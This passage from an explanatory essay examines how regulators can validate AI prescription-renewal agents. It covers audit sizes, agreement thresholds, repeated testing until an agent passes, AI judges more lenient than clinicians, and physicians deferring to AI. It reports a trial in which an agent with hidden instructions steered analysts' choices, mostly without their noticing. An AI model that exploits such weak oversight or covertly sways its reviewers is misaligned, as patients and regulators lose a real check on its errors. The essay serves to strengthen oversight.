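|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Requests that each reviewed case represents | 2 | 38 |
| Stop cases found | 100 | 2 |
| Misses found | 10 | 1 |
| Estimated stop cases in the whole group | 200 | 76 |
| Estimated misses in the whole group | 20 | 38 |

The physicians found 102 stop cases in 1,000 reviews. A random sample of the same size would have contained about 14.

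Estimates for all 20,000 requests require weighting each reviewed case by the number of requests it represents. This gives 58 misses among 276 stop cases, a miss rate of 21%. Without the weights, the miss rate would appear to be 11% (11 of 102), and misses would appear to make up 1.1% of all requests instead of 0.3%.

The single miss found among the unflagged requests accounts for 38 of the 58 estimated misses. If the agent had caught that case, the estimated miss rate would have been 7%. Even if the physicians had found no misses in the 500 unflagged requests they reviewed, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of 114 misses among all unflagged requests. Enrichment is therefore a very efficient way to find the dangers that someone thought to flag, but finding the others still requires a large random sample.

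Engineers who test self-driving cars use a similar method called importance sampling, which exposes the software to rare, dangerous traffic far more often than real roads would. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need detailed data or a validated simulation. A simulation of renewals would need invented patients who resemble real ones closely enough, and that resemblance is hard to verify.

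### What a random audit can catch

In the last phase of Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of AI Policy, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. If the physicians choose these renewals at random, any given severe error has a 5 to 10% chance of being among them.

Suppose the agent renews 20,000 prescriptions a year and makes 20 severe errors. A 5% audit covers 1,000 renewals and finds one of the errors on average, but it has a 36% chance of finding none. A 10% audit has a 12% chance of finding none. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one severe error, the agent must have made 59 of them under a 5% audit, or 29 under a 10% audit, and the patients affected will already have received the drug.

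Audits are much better at detecting common problems than rare ones. If physicians normally reject 9% of renewals and a software update raises that to 20%, an audit of 100 renewals would probably show the increase within a month. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 could go unnoticed for a year.

The contract provides other ways to find errors. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a physician, patients can ask for a physician at any point, and Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of. Unlike the audit, these checks cover every renewal. But they depend on someone noticing a problem, and a pharmacist is unlikely to know about bruises that the patient never mentioned.

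Stratifying the audit would also help here. If anticoagulants were 5% of the 20,000 renewals, physicians could review all 1,000 of them and 2% of the rest. That is 1,380 reviews, or about 7% of the total, which is within the contract's range.

### Testing until the agent passes

The calculations so far assume that the regulator fixes the number of cases in advance and looks at the results only once. In a pilot, the developer usually watches the results as they arrive and may be able to try again after a failure.

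An agent with a severe-error rate of 1.2% should fail, but it has a 5% chance of getting through one batch of 250 cases without a severe error. If the developer can submit up to ten separate batches and needs only one to be clean, the chance of passing rises to 40%. If the developer instead keeps a running count over the same 2,500 cases and stops as soon as 250 in a row are clean, the chance is about 80%.

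Repeated testing also weakens agreement thresholds. An agent that agrees with physicians in 97% of cases has a 13% chance of scoring above 98% on a given batch of 250, but a 75% chance of doing so at least once in ten batches. A developer might keep testing until a batch passes without meaning to cheat, sincerely believing that the failed batches were bad luck.

If the agent hasn't changed, one remedy is to estimate its error rate from all 2,500 cases, since the nine failed batches are as informative as the clean one. Another is to fix the number of attempts in advance and require a longer run of clean cases to pass. With ten attempts, the agent would need 439 clean cases in a row within one attempt, instead of about 250, to keep the total risk of wrongly passing at 5%.

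The Utah Department of Commerce requires "consistent safety" in the first phase. To make that a statistical test, the state would have to specify the number of cases, the number of attempts and what happens to the results of a failed attempt.

### What counts as one observation

The rule of three treats 1,000 reviews as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. They are worth less than that if the agent tends to be right or wrong about whole groups of similar cases, as it would be if it didn't know about a particular drug interaction. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

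design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and r is the correlation between errors within a group. Suppose the 1,000 reviews cover 50 drugs with 20 patients each, so m is 20, and r is 0.1. The design effect is then 2.9, so the reviews give about as much information as 345 independent ones. The upper limit on the severe-error rate rises from 0.3% to 0.9%.

In the extreme case, the drug combination alone determines whether the agent errs. If the 1,000 patients had only 40 different combinations, the sample size is 40, and the agent could still err on 7% of the combinations it will encounter. A regulator who wants more evidence should ask for new combinations instead of more patients with the old ones.

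Developers can also inflate the sample by counting each input to a decision as a separate case. Salako and Muhammad instead count each decision by the car's monitor as one observation, however many camera or sensor readings it used. Even then, they say, independence between observations is "only approximate, at best", because one decision affects the next.

For an agent that carries out long tasks, it matters whether the experts agreed with each step or with the finished task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step task without an error about 61% of the time (0.99^50). To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, it would have to get 99.98% of the steps right. The health assessment in Doctronic's contract has eight parts, from confirming the dose to reviewing symptoms. With 99% accuracy on each part, about 92% of assessments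 would contain no error.

Independence is again a strong assumption. At 99% agreement per step, a 50-step task contains half an error on average. If no task has more than one error, 50% of tasks are error-free, but if the errors are concentrated in as few tasks as possible, 99% are. Step-level agreement is the same in both cases. Some errors are also harmless or get corrected later in the task. Having experts judge whole tasks is better, even though it yields far fewer observations.

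Even a whole task done correctly shows only that the agent succeeded once. In *Humanity’s First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

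Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong, so these figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The questions also didn't involve tools or actions. But the drop from one try to several is relevant to agreement gates, because a physician who reviews a renewal sees only one run of the agent. The agent might have decided differently on a second run, or if the same patient had described a symptom in other words.

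A developer can check the agent's consistency with little effort by running each stop case several times with small changes in wording. These extra runs don't enlarge the sample for the rule of three. If 59 stop cases each go through the agent four times, the sample is still 59 cases.

### The same calculation for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applies this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (by the rule of three, 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

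That is the most favorable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of proving that the rate is lower. More common outcomes take far fewer miles to test. The cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to show that they match human drivers on those measures.

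Kalra and Paddock also estimated that the same fleet would need 400 years to measure its death rate to within 20%, if that rate were similar to human drivers'. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Derek Jones called this figure silly, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the required distance in 14 years. Strigini, who studies software reliability, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what would justify allowing the cars onto the roads in large numbers. Regulators can learn a lot from a large fleet once it is on the roads, but that is too late to help them decide whether to permit it.

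Waymo's driverless taxis now provide some of that later evidence. According to the trade publication EVwire, they had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. That is about 3 such crashes instead of 48, a difference far too large to be luck. Even zero deaths would be weak evidence of a lower death rate, because human drivers at the 2013 national rate would average only 2.4 deaths over that distance and would have none 9% of the time.

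In Atlanta, Waymo reported significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 5.4 million miles. But a typical driver would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, too few to show whether Waymo does better on those. Similarly, a renewal agent's rejected renewals are common enough that a few hundred reviews can measure their rate fairly well, but showing that it makes a fatal error no more than once in 100,000 renewals would take 300,000 renewals without one.

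### When earlier evidence can replace cases

A developer could object that the rule of three ignores everything people knew about the agent before the review. By the time a pilot starts, engineers have tested the agent and built safeguards around it. Strigini makes the same criticism of Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much such knowledge is worth. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor makes one main claim in advance, the probability θ that the error rate already meets a strict goal, g. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that claim. If the goal has been met, the error rate is exactly g. If it hasn't, the rate is only just above the limit p that the regulator wants to rule out, which makes a bad system as hard as possible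 to detect. After n cases without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In one example, the goal is for self-driving cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

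To apply the formula to renewals, suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain a severe error, and the developer's goal is 1 in 100,000.

| Confidence before the review that the agent meets the goal | Reviews needed with no severe error |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,200 |
| 50% | about 3,000 |
| 90% | about 750 |

The rule of three also gives 3,000, so prior evidence reduces the number of reviews needed only if it makes the regulator more than about 50% confident. For 250 reviews to be enough, the regulator would have to be almost 94% confident before the first one. Nearly all of the final 95% would then come from the earlier evidence, and the reviews would add little more than one percentage point. The objection is correct, but a regulator who accepts it should examine that earlier evidence at least as closely as the agreement rate.

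Zhao and colleagues suggest two sources for such confidence. One is a simple safety system that doesn't rely on machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. For renewals, this could be a fixed rule that stops every request involving a listed drug interaction. The other is a record of how many similar systems turned out to be safe after passing similar checks. AI agents that prescribe drugs have hardly any such record yet, and a company's own confidence in its product can't replace either source.

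The savings also disappear once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths during testing, the assessor who began with 90% confidence needs 79 billion miles to support a claim that takes 5 billion with Kalra and Paddock's method.

Finally, the earlier evidence has to come from the same kind of work. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a related method to a self-driving car that moves to a somewhat easier setting. In its example, 1,000 failure-free test scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one.

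## When the experts themselves disagree or are wrong

The comparison of agents A, B and C assumed an expert who recognizes every stop case, but real experts miss some and often disagree with one another. Percent agreement measures reliability, or how consistently raters give the same answer. Whether to let an agent act alone depends on validity, or whether the answers are correct. Raters who keep contradicting each other can't all be right, so low reliability is a warning about validity. High reliability is a much weaker sign that the answers are correct, because raters can agree on a wrong one.

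### A blind spot that the agent and the expert share

Suppose 10 of 1,000 renewal requests should be stopped, 4 of them because the patient has started a new drug that interacts dangerously with the one they want renewed. Neither the agent nor the reviewing physician knows about the interaction, so both approve those 4 requests and stop the other 6. They agree on all 1,000 requests, kappa is 1, and the agent's measured miss rate is zero, although its true miss rate is 40%. Reviewing another 10,000 requests in the same way would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct it.

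An agent and a physician can easily share a gap like this. The agent may have learned from the guidelines physicians use and the records they write. A developer who adjusts the agent until it matches its reviewers also teaches it their mistakes. AI systems can also share blind spots. Li and colleagues warn that a language model grading another model from the same family may give high scores to errors that neither can recognize.

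Knowing the expert's error rate at least makes it possible to put limits on the agent's. For a yes-or-no decision, the agent's error rate lies between the difference and the sum of the expert's error rate and the rate of disagreement. If a physician is wrong in 5% of cases and the agent disagrees with the physician in 3%, the agent could be wrong in anywhere from 2% to 8% of cases. The rate is 2% if every disagreement corrects one of the physician's errors, and 8% if the agent repeats all of those errors and is also wrong in every disagreement.

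### Agreeing as often as experts agree with each other

Utah officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the Doctronic AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is a reasonable way to allow for imperfect experts. If two competent physicians agree on 90% of requests, it makes little sense to require an agent to agree with them on 99%.

The State of Utah slides give no figures for either rate, but the results from the first five months give some idea of how much physicians differ. A second physician would have approved about two thirds of the AI-recommended renewals that the first one held back. The AI's miss rate was 25% if the first physicians were right, but about 10% if the second were. The slides also mention a third-party validation of the reported data, which could confirm the percentages without showing which physicians were right.

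Even an exact match between the two rates can hide a dangerous agent. Suppose two physicians review 1,000 requests, of which 100 are borderline and 10 are clearly dangerous. The physicians disagree with each other on 30 of the borderline requests, so they agree 97% of the time. Agents D and E each side with one physician on 15 of those 30 and with the other physician on the other 15. Each agent also contradicts both physicians on 15 more requests, as follows:

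| Requests on which the agent contradicts both physicians | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Routine (890 requests) | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline (100 requests) | 15 | 5 |
| Clearly dangerous (10 requests) | 0 | 10 |
| **Agreement with each physician** | **97%** | **97%** |

Both agents agree with each physician exactly as often as the physicians agree with each other. But agent D differs from them only on requests where reasonable physicians might also differ, while agent E renews the drug for every patient in clear danger. The agents also score the same on the 970 requests where the physicians agree, since each contradicts them on 15. To tell the agents apart, someone has to sort the requests by how dangerous they are.

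The officials' standard also gets easier to meet as the experts agree less with each other. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, had GPT-4 and four medical experts compare 246 pairs of medical summaries, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. All four experts gave the same answer for only 19% of the pairs, and at least three did for 54%. These figures imply that two randomly chosen experts would agree between 44% and 52% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the individual experts 37% to 51% of the time, so it came close to the officials' standard. But the experts barely agreed with each other more than chance would predict (their average kappa was 0.04 to 0.24, depending on the dataset), so matching them is not much of an achievement.

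This is the study from Li and colleagues' review in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority in only about 51%. Much of the drop occurs because matching at least one expert by chance is easier than matching the majority. When the experts give two different answers, a random guess among the three options has a two-in-three chance of matching one of them. Since the experts were rarely unanimous, guessing would match at least one of them at least 60% of the time, but the majority only a third of the time. GPT-4 therefore beat guessing by at most 23 percentage points on the first measure and by about 18 on the second.

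Chen and colleagues also examined the 42 pairs on which GPT-4 matched no expert. It declared a tie in 35 of them, and in the other 7 it preferred a summary that no expert chose. Those 7 are the disagreements most worth investigating, and neither agreement rate distinguishes them from the ties.

### AI judges that are more lenient than clinicians

Disagreements that all go in the dangerous direction are worse than the same number going both ways. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply would point out the missing information, express uncertainty or ask a question. Four AI models replied to the shortened messages and then judged all 200 replies. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians judged 50 of the replies without knowing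 which model wrote them or what the AI judges had decided.

The two independent clinicians agreed on 74% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.47. One accepted 52% as suitably cautious, and the other accepted 70%. The AI judges accepted 66 to 84%. In the next table, "lenient" is the number of replies that the AI accepted and the clinician rejected, and "strict" is the number that the AI rejected and the clinician accepted.

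| AI judge | Agreement with the stricter clinician | Lenient / strict | Agreement with the more lenient clinician | Lenient / strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 17 / 1 | 78% | 9 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64% | 16 / 2 | 78% | 8 / 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 / 2 | 70% | 8 / 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78% | 9 / 2 | 76% | 5 / 7 |

Grok agreed with each clinician more often than the clinicians agreed with each other, so it would meet the standard Utah officials described. Yet it accepted 9 of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician considered overconfident. The more lenient clinician accepted 11 of those 24, so Grok was arguably behaving like another clinician. Whether it was too lenient depends on which clinician was right. GPT-5.5's leniency is harder to defend, since it accepted 17.

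Agreement among the AI judges didn't establish that a reply was acceptable either. Of the 31 replies that all four accepted, the stricter clinician rejected 8 and the more lenient one rejected 5. GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges accepted 70% of them on average. Part of that gap reflects GPT-5.5's general leniency, and the rest could be chance in a sample this small.

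Cutting messages in half was a crude method. Afrasyab found that 14 of the 33 distinct prompts behind the 50 replies were still answerable, and that 7 were rewriting or administrative tasks. But excluding such prompts made the AI judges look more lenient. Their average acceptance rate was 21 percentage points above the human majority's on all 50 replies, and 29 points above it on the 28 that remained.

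### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the right answer

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' error rates without a reference standard. Their latent-class model treats the true answer to each case as a hidden category and gives each rater a separate set of error rates for each category. The calculation can start by estimating each rater's error rates against the majority vote. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right, giving more weight to the more accurate raters. It re-estimates the error rates from these probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

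A simplified version shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. If two raters make independent errors, and each is as accurate on stop cases as on harmless ones, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first rater's accuracy − 1) × (2 × second rater's accuracy − 1)

Three raters give three such equations, which is enough to find three unknown accuracies if the raters are better than chance. Suppose two physicians agree with each other on 82% of cases, and an agent agrees with each of them on 88%. Solving the equations gives an accuracy of 90% for each physician and 97.5% for the agent. The agent's 88% agreement with either physician could not, on its own, show that it is more accurate than they are.

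But this works only if the errors are independent. Suppose a shared blind spot makes all three raters wrong about 10% of cases, and they perform as before on the rest. Agreement rises to about 84% between the physicians and 89% between the agent and each physician. The model now estimates the agent's accuracy at 98%, although it is really 88%. Dawid and Skene's full model allows for different error rates on stop cases and harmless ones, but it also assumes errors are independent given the true answer. Hard cases violate this assumption even without a blind spot, because several raters tend to get the same ones wrong.

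### Testing whether an AI can replace a human rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether an AI is a good substitute for a person who labels data. Their test needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 cases. It works as follows:

- Leave out one person and check, in each case, whether the AI or that person agrees better with the others.
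- Calculate the share of cases in which the AI does at least as well as the person, and the share in which the person does at least as well as the AI.
- Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 20 percentage points for experts.
- Count a win for the AI if its share is still significantly larger, then repeat for every other person. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of them.

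At least one of six AI models passed Calderon and colleagues' test on nine of the ten datasets they tried. The test assumes that the other people's collective answer is the best available guide to the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal rater by their measure always gives the majority answer, so an agent would lose points for being right when most physicians are wrong.

The 20-point allowance is a bigger problem for safety. Suppose 1% of requests are stop cases and the physicians recognize them all. Agent A, which approves everything, does at least as well as any physician in 99% of cases, while the physician does at least as well as agent A in 100%. Subtracting 20 points lowers the physician's share to 80%, so agent A wins easily. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for such lopsided data and suggest stricter thresholds when the stakes are high, but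 a prescribing pilot that used the standard test would let agent A through.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that doesn't need the same people to rate every case. It replaces one of three human answers in each case with the AI's and uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much agreement among the three answers falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. Agent A would fail, because alpha would fall from 1 to about 0.5.

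Omar and colleagues also had one set of images with known correct labels to compare their results against. People labeled 94% of these images correctly on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test tracks accuracy when people are usually right. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the AI limits every test that relies on human labels.

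They also found that a model answering at random could pass the test when human agreement fell below an alpha of 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Judging by their kappas, the medical experts in Chen and colleagues' study would have fallen short of 0.2 on four of the five datasets.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Some cases have no single right answer. Afrasyab suggests that the two clinicians may have followed different but defensible policies, one preferring to ask for information before advising and the other accepting conditional advice. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable instead of forcing them to choose one.

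Suppose 100 patients have slightly overdue blood tests, and physicians consider it reasonable either to renew or to wait. If they have to choose one answer, they renew for 70 of the patients, more or less at random. An agent that also renews for a random 70 would match them on about 58 requests, while one that renews for 30 would match them on about 42. The first agent's decisions are no better, but its 16 extra matches would more than offset 10 dangerous renewals elsewhere. If physicians could mark both answers, neither agent would gain an advantage from these 100 patients. The dangerous renewals would stand out, because no physician would have marked "renew" as reasonable for them.

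Guerdan and colleagues tested the idea with five commercial language models that rated whether online comments were toxic. The usual validation methods selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by the researchers' own approach.

Their statistical model assumes that all raters are equally prone to slips when marking the reasonable answers, and that raters who consider the same answers reasonable would choose among them in the same way if forced to pick one. Afrasyab's clinicians may well break the second assumption, since a clinician who prefers to ask first would consistently choose the more cautious answer. Physicians might also mark both answers just to avoid committing themselves, so a pilot would have to check whether they do this on clearly dangerous cases.

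### When the agent is better than the experts

An agent that is always right can fail a test of agreement with experts. If the reviewing physician is wrong in 3% of cases, that agent agrees with the physician only 97% of the time and misses Legion Health's first pass mark of more than 98%. An agent that copied all the physician's decisions, including the errors, would score 100%.

The agreement rate may also have counted the AI's better performance as failure in the study by Hayat and colleagues that Doctronic submitted to Utah. Expert reviewers preferred the AI in 36.1% of the cases where the top diagnoses differed, or about 7% of all encounters. Counting these encounters as successes would raise the AI's score from 81% to 88%.

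Reviewing only the cases where an agent and the experts disagreed can raise the agent's score but never lower it. For example, if an AI and a clinician gave the same wrong diagnosis, the case still counts as a success. A fair review would also include a random sample of the cases where the agent and the experts agreed.

The gap can be much larger. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), an AI called Doctorina (not Doctronic's system) gave the reference diagnosis in 82% of 150 cases, while physicians gave it in 57%. If the physicians' diagnoses had been the reference standard, Doctorina could have scored at most 75%, because it must have disagreed with them in at least 25% of cases. When the scorers also accepted the alternative diagnoses listed in the reference, the gap shrank, with Doctorina at 97% and physicians at 85%. Both comparisons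 depend on the reference diagnoses being right.

### Outcomes and expert panels

Patient outcomes can reveal errors that the agent and the physicians share. But some harms take months to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced the agent several times. Luck also makes individual outcomes misleading. Suppose 20 of 1,000 anticoagulant renewals are mistakes, and 5% of those patients have a serious bleed, compared with 0.5% of the others. About one bleed would follow a mistaken renewal and five would follow correct ones. Someone who judged each renewal by its outcome would count about five correct renewals as mistakes and miss about 19 of the 20 actual mistakes.

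Outcomes are also missing for many decisions. If the agent refuses a renewal, nobody learns whether the drug would have harmed the patient, so outcomes are of little use for measuring false alarms. While physicians review every decision in advance, they prevent the harms that would reveal the agent's misses. Even after that review ends, a patient who goes to the hospital may never tell Doctronic.

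A panel of physicians can answer within days and is usually more accurate than one physician. If three physicians are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 97% of the time. If half of each physician's errors fall on the same cases, the majority is right only 94% of the time.

The choice of panel members also affects the result. In Afrasyab's study, the author served as the third rater and agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of 50 replies, so the majority accepted 54%, close to the stricter clinician's own rate. If the author had shared the more lenient clinician's standards, the majority would have accepted closer to 70%. Panel members may also defer to a senior colleague, or judge a decision harshly because they know it ended badly. They can avoid both problems by voting separately, before any discussion and without knowing the outcome.

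Adding another physician with the same training does little to correct a shared blind spot. It would be more useful to have a clinical pharmacist check a random sample of the renewals that the agent and the physicians all approved, since a pharmacist might know of the interaction that the others missed.

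## Whether reviewers judge independently of the AI

A physician who knows about a dangerous drug interaction may still approve an agent's recommendation that overlooks it, because they trust the agent and don't check. An agreement rate counts that approval the same as a decision the physician reached alone, even though the approval provides no new evidence about the agent.

A physician can approve a recommended renewal just by reading the recommendation and seeing no reason to object, whereas deciding on a renewal requires working out what to ask, getting the answers and weighing them. Physicians in the Doctronic pilot had the easier task, because the AI had already interviewed the patient and recommended what to do.

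### How deference raises agreement

Suppose a reviewer defers in a share d of cases, meaning that they accept the agent's decision without forming their own. In the remaining cases they judge independently and match the agent at a rate q. Then

measured agreement = d + (1 − d)q

| Share of cases in which the reviewer defers | Measured agreement if q is 80% | Measured agreement if q is 90% |
|---|---|---|
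| 0% | 80% | 90% |
| 25% | 85% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 75% | 95% | 97.5% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% |

When reviewers defer to the AI, they also hide some of its misses, and kappa doesn't correct for this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are stop cases, and an agent misses 40 of them and raises 60 false alarms. A physician who judges every case correctly and independently would agree with it 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. If the physician defers to the agent in a random half of the cases, only 20 misses and 30 false alarms appear as disagreements. Agreement rises to 95% and kappa to 0.75, while the measured miss rate falls from 40% to 18%.

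The formula assumes that reviewers defer equally often on easy and hard cases. Agreement doesn't rise if they defer only where they would have agreed anyway, but it rises by the full d if they defer only where they would have disagreed, perhaps because those cases are the hardest to judge. With q at 90%, deferring in just the hardest tenth of cases could produce perfect agreement.

Utah's published percentages don't show how much the physicians deferred to the AI. Suppose some physicians copied the AI in 60% of cases and, in the other 40%, approved a random 77.5% of requests without reading them. They would approve 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.775) and 31% of the cases that it escalated (0.40 × 0.775), as Utah's physicians did. Nobody should believe that this happened, but we can't distinguish these physicians from careful ones using the percentages alone.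 We can rule out only complete deference, since Utah's physicians overruled the AI in 9% of its recommended renewals and 31% of its escalations.

### A trial in which a coin flip chose the AI's position

To measure deference, we need to know how often reviewers would have matched the AI if they hadn't seen its decision. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, arranged this in a randomized trial, which it summarized in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The full account is by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

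Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, studying data from a fictional farming cooperative. They all had experience in causal inference, the estimation of causes and effects from data. Their job was to estimate how much an advisory service had raised farms' productivity and to recommend whether to expand or discontinue it. Along the way they had to make four choices, each between two defensible options:

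- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare, or as yield relative to operating costs
- compare how farms changed after enrolling, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences
- estimate the effect on the enrolled farms, or on the full membership
- give every farm the same weight, or give larger producers more

For each choice and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

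On the four analytical choices, analysts chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option that was, so analysts who ignored the agent would match it half the time, whatever they preferred and whichever option was better. This makes q 50%, and solving 0.86 = d + (1 − d) × 0.5 gives a d of 72%. This matches Herdagdelen and colleagues' main estimate that the agent's support made analysts 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option.

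This is evidence about deference because of the coin flip. In a pilot like Utah's, a high rate of agreement on renewals could reflect either the quality of the AI's reasoning or the physicians' deference. But a coin flip favors the better option only half the time, so quality can't explain a match rate of 86%. For the same reason, the trial can't show that following the agent was a mistake. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't show whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Persuasion is more respectable, but either way the analyst's choice depends on the agent's, so it isn't an independent check.

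Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, reports that an AI agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when analysts had already taken a position, 60% switched if the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more than if it agreed.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the positions assigned for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This matters for renewals because the AI chooses the follow-up questions for the patient. A physician could decide carefully and still reach the decision that those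 questions led toward.

The analysts' own accounts showed little of this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The 15% is a little less striking than it looks, because people justifying a choice usually give reasons without saying who suggested them. Turner (2026) still concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture.

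Experts also underestimated outside influence on their judgment before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed real estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. So a regulator can't find out whether physicians are deferring to an AI just by asking them.

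### How far the trial applies to physicians

The 72% does not estimate how often physicians defer. The trial used one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, whereas a physician who renews blood-pressure drugs knows the subject. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of professional analysis experience. Both options in the trial were defensible, while a stop case has a right answer that a physician can recognize. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, points out that little was at stake and suspects that people are harder to influence when a task matters to them.

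Unlike most agents, this one had instructions to take sides, but agents without such instructions also favor certain options. Cornelißen reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned position, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. He also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started, so the registration offers less protection against choosing an analysis to suit the results. An effect of 72 points is too large for that to be a serious worry, but the late registration is a reason to be more careful with the exploratory findings.

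Deferring to the AI may even have been sensible. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. Those done without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. This comparison is weak because only 11 analysts worked without AI, and they had chosen to, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Still, people have good reason to trust a tool that is usually right, and trusting it can improve their work while making their agreement with it less informative.

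### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate of it in medicine comes from Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

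| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, the last column estimates d, because a radiologist who defers is right when the suggestion is right and wrong when it is wrong, while one who doesn't defer does equally well on both sets. If Utah's physicians deferred as often as the very experienced radiologists did, they would catch only about 63% of the misses they would have caught on their own, so the true number of those misses would be about 1.6 times the measured number.

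A real product would presumably be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. It isn't clear which way this would change the result, because reviewers who rarely see an error may trust the product more.

Inconvenience also makes reviewers more likely to defer to the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort. In a renewal pilot, approving might take one click, while objecting means requesting a laboratory result and explaining why.

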